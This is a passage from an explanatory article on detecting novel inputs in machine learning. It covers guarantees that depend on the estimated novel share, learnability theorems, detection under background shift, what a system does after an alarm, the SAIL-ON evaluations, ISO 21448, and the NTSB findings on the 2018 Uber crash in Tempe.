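With a 10% share, the method achieved its result using 10,000 examples, while the theorem would have required about 860,000 to guarantee it. The estimated thresholds still caused false alarms on 8.8% of familiar inputs, compared with 3.7% for a perfectly placed threshold. On six standard collections of real data, with a 95% target, false alarms ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% of familiar inputs. They were more frequent on two image collections.

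### The novel share and the first zebra

A user rarely knows α exactly. If the user's estimate is too high, the guarantee still holds, provided that novel inputs tend to get higher novelty scores. In the example, if the true share is 10% but the user assumes 12%, the formula gives a miss rate of 19% instead of 5%. The algorithm then lowers the threshold until the estimated miss rate is acceptable, which catches more novel insects but raises more false alarms. If the user assumes 8%, the formula gives a negative miss rate, and the algorithm raises the threshold too far.

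Caution can increase false alarms much more than it improves detection. When Liu and colleagues overstated the proportion of novel inputs in the data by one percentage point or less, the share of novel inputs caught rose by one to five points, while the false alarm rate rose by one to 34 points.

The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the field sample, although the proportion of inputs that are novel may change. If an ecologist's field sample contained zebras but no aardvarks, the guarantee doesn't cover aardvarks. Even for kinds that were in the sample, the guarantee applies only to the average across all novel inputs. If 95% of the novel animals are zebras and 5% are aardvarks, a system can catch 95% of novel animals and miss every aardvark. Liu and colleagues say that their kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who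 can choose the next inputs.

### When detection cannot be learned

That result depends on the field sample. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked what a system can learn from seen classes alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error rate converges to the best possible rate as its training set grows, whichever new classes appear from a stated range.

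If the range includes everything, no algorithm can do this. Suppose some zebra photographs are so blurred that they could equally be of wildebeest. A classifier that accepts everything makes no detection errors on wildebeest, and one that rejects everything makes none on zebras. No single classifier can do both, because it must treat identical pictures alike. The best compromise depends on how common zebras are, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues formalize this as the condition that, for every possible mixture of the two groups, the lowest achievable error must equal the weighted average of the lowest errors on each group separately.

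Fang and colleagues prove that, under conditions many common types of model meet, detection can remain unlearnable even when no picture could belong to both groups. For fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that this offers little practical reassurance.

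They also prove that detection is learnable in some narrower settings, including when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to AUROC, where similar impossibility results hold, and advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more optimistic. It relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of training examples needed may depend on the unknown data, with no limit fixed in advance. Separation between familiar and novel inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if there is always a gap of known width between them.

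If the gap between familiar and novel inputs is wider than τ, the system can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts a novel input, but it wrongly rejects familiar ones that lie too far from every training example. These mistakes become rarer as the training set grows. A distant class such as cars might leave such a gap in a good feature space, but a new kind of antelope may not. The system also needs to know τ, which nobody supplies in practice.

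### When the familiar classes change too

A new site usually differs from the old one in its light, cameras and mix of familiar animals as well as its species, and this breaks Liu and colleagues' subtraction. In the earlier example, suppose the new site's lighting makes familiar insects look slightly odd, so that 88% of them score below the threshold instead of 90%. The threshold still misses 5% of novel insects, but the formula now gives a miss rate of −13%. The algorithm would therefore raise the threshold and miss more novel insects, even though the user gave it the correct share of novel insects.

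Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, developed the CoLOR method for this problem. It assumes that some model in the chosen family can perfectly separate the new class from the familiar ones, and that every kind of familiar picture at the new site had some chance of appearing in the training data, even if rarely. They prove that a weaker condition, which an earlier method used when only the proportions of familiar classes changed, is no longer enough, because in some cases that meet it no algorithm does better than chance.

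CoLOR trains on labelled pictures from the old site and unlabelled ones from the new site. It looks for a detector that flags a required share of the new site's pictures while flagging as few of the old site's as possible. It trains several detectors at once, each for a different guess at the novel share. Among those that flag less than 1% of held-out pictures from the old site, it keeps the one that flags the most pictures from the new site. Familiar scenes in a new mixture still resemble some old pictures, so a detector that flagged them would tend to break the 1% limit. A simpler method would train a network to tell the two sites apart and treat whatever looks typical of the new site as novel, but that network might learn only the difference in lighting.

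The main test used photographs of places. The familiar classes were indoor scenes such as shops and workplaces, and the new class, a type of outdoor scene, made up about 7% of the new pictures. The table compares results with and without a shift in the familiar classes. The discriminator is the network that tells the sites apart, and ARPL and ZOC are the rejection methods described earlier.

| | AUROC, no shift → shift | OSCR area, no shift → shift |
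|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.81 |
| Discriminator | 1.00 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| ARPL | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| ZOC | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.49 → 0.48 |

The discriminator has the larger OSCR area when the new class is the only change, so protection against shift lowers performance for a user who doesn't need it. With the shift, CoLOR named 83% of the familiar scenes correctly, compared with 72% for a classifier trained only on the old site, so learning to detect the new class accompanied better accuracy on the old ones. An OSCR area of 0.81 is close to the limit that 83% accuracy allows, so most of the remaining loss comes from misnaming familiar scenes.

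Mountains are easy to distinguish from shops, so they fit the assumption of perfect separation. But on small photographs of everyday objects, CoLOR's AUROC averaged only 0.77, and three other methods had slightly larger areas under the OSCR curve. CoLOR also needs a batch of pictures from the new site before it can train, so it can't help with the first zebra photographed there.

### What happens after the alarm

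Fern and colleagues ended their 2017 presentation by asking what a system should do when an alarm goes off, and how to prove that the detector and the response are safe together. In Creighton's interview *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (2018), Dietterich suggested that a self-driving car might slow down and pull over. But if the strange object is a blanket of snow on an icy road, hard braking may cause a skid or a collision from behind. His general advice was to remove energy from the system, but he saw no universal solution.

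A simple calculation shows how much the response matters:

chance of harm from a novel object = P(missed) × P(harm if missed) + P(flagged) × P(harm if flagged)

Suppose a car's detector misses 5% of novel objects. A missed object leads to harm 20% of the time, and a flagged one still does 10% of the time because the car responds poorly. The overall chance of harm from a novel object is then 10.5%. Reducing the miss rate to 1% lowers it only to 10.1%. Improving the response instead, so that flagged objects lead to harm 2% of the time, lowers it to 2.9%. False alarms add further risk because each may make the car brake unnecessarily.

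### Measuring the whole system

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that began in 2019, tested complete systems in this way. Evaluators ran an agent through a series of trials in a familiar setting, such as a board game or a simulated physical task, and then changed something without announcing it. They measured whether the agent detected the change, how long it took to do so, and whether it had raised false alarms beforehand. They also compared its task performance before and after the change.

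The simplest such comparison is a ratio:

performance retained = performance after the change / performance before it

A system whose score falls from 90 to 72 retains 80% of its performance, while one whose score falls from 60 to 57 retains 95% despite being worse throughout, so evaluators also need to compare each system with a common baseline system. Tracking the score over later trials also shows whether the system recovers, which a test of a fixed classifier cannot show. But an agent can retain all its performance without detecting a change that does not affect the task, so evaluators need to measure detection and performance separately.

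The automotive standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor or classifier is not good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Can become known through testing | Search for these and reduce them |

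Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can test the known hazards directly, but for the unknown ones they need long road trials, simulations and varied test cases, and can only argue that few are left.

A scenario is "unknown" here if the developers have not foreseen it, whatever classes the classifier has. A car may have no class for kangaroos, but if its developers planned for unclassified animals and it slows down safely for them, the scenario is known and not hazardous. A hazard that nobody foresaw may also involve only objects the classifier has classes for, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road.

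### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

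The sensors detected the pedestrian nearly six seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, so detection was not the problem. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software changed its label for her several times, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never settled on "pedestrian", although that was one of its classes.

The system labeled unknown objects "other", so in a sense the classifier did what much of this literature recommends and did not name an object it could not identify. But the planning software treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the planner also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving steadily across the road.

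Even the correct label might not have saved the pedestrian. The system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it would not have predicted that she would keep walking into its lane even if it had confidently classified her as a pedestrian. Its braking was also not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to investigators' documents reported by KPBS (2019).

The system recognised the danger a little over a second before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking, as KQED reported from the preliminary findings. The human operator was supposed to watch the road and take over, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised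 Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually drives well.
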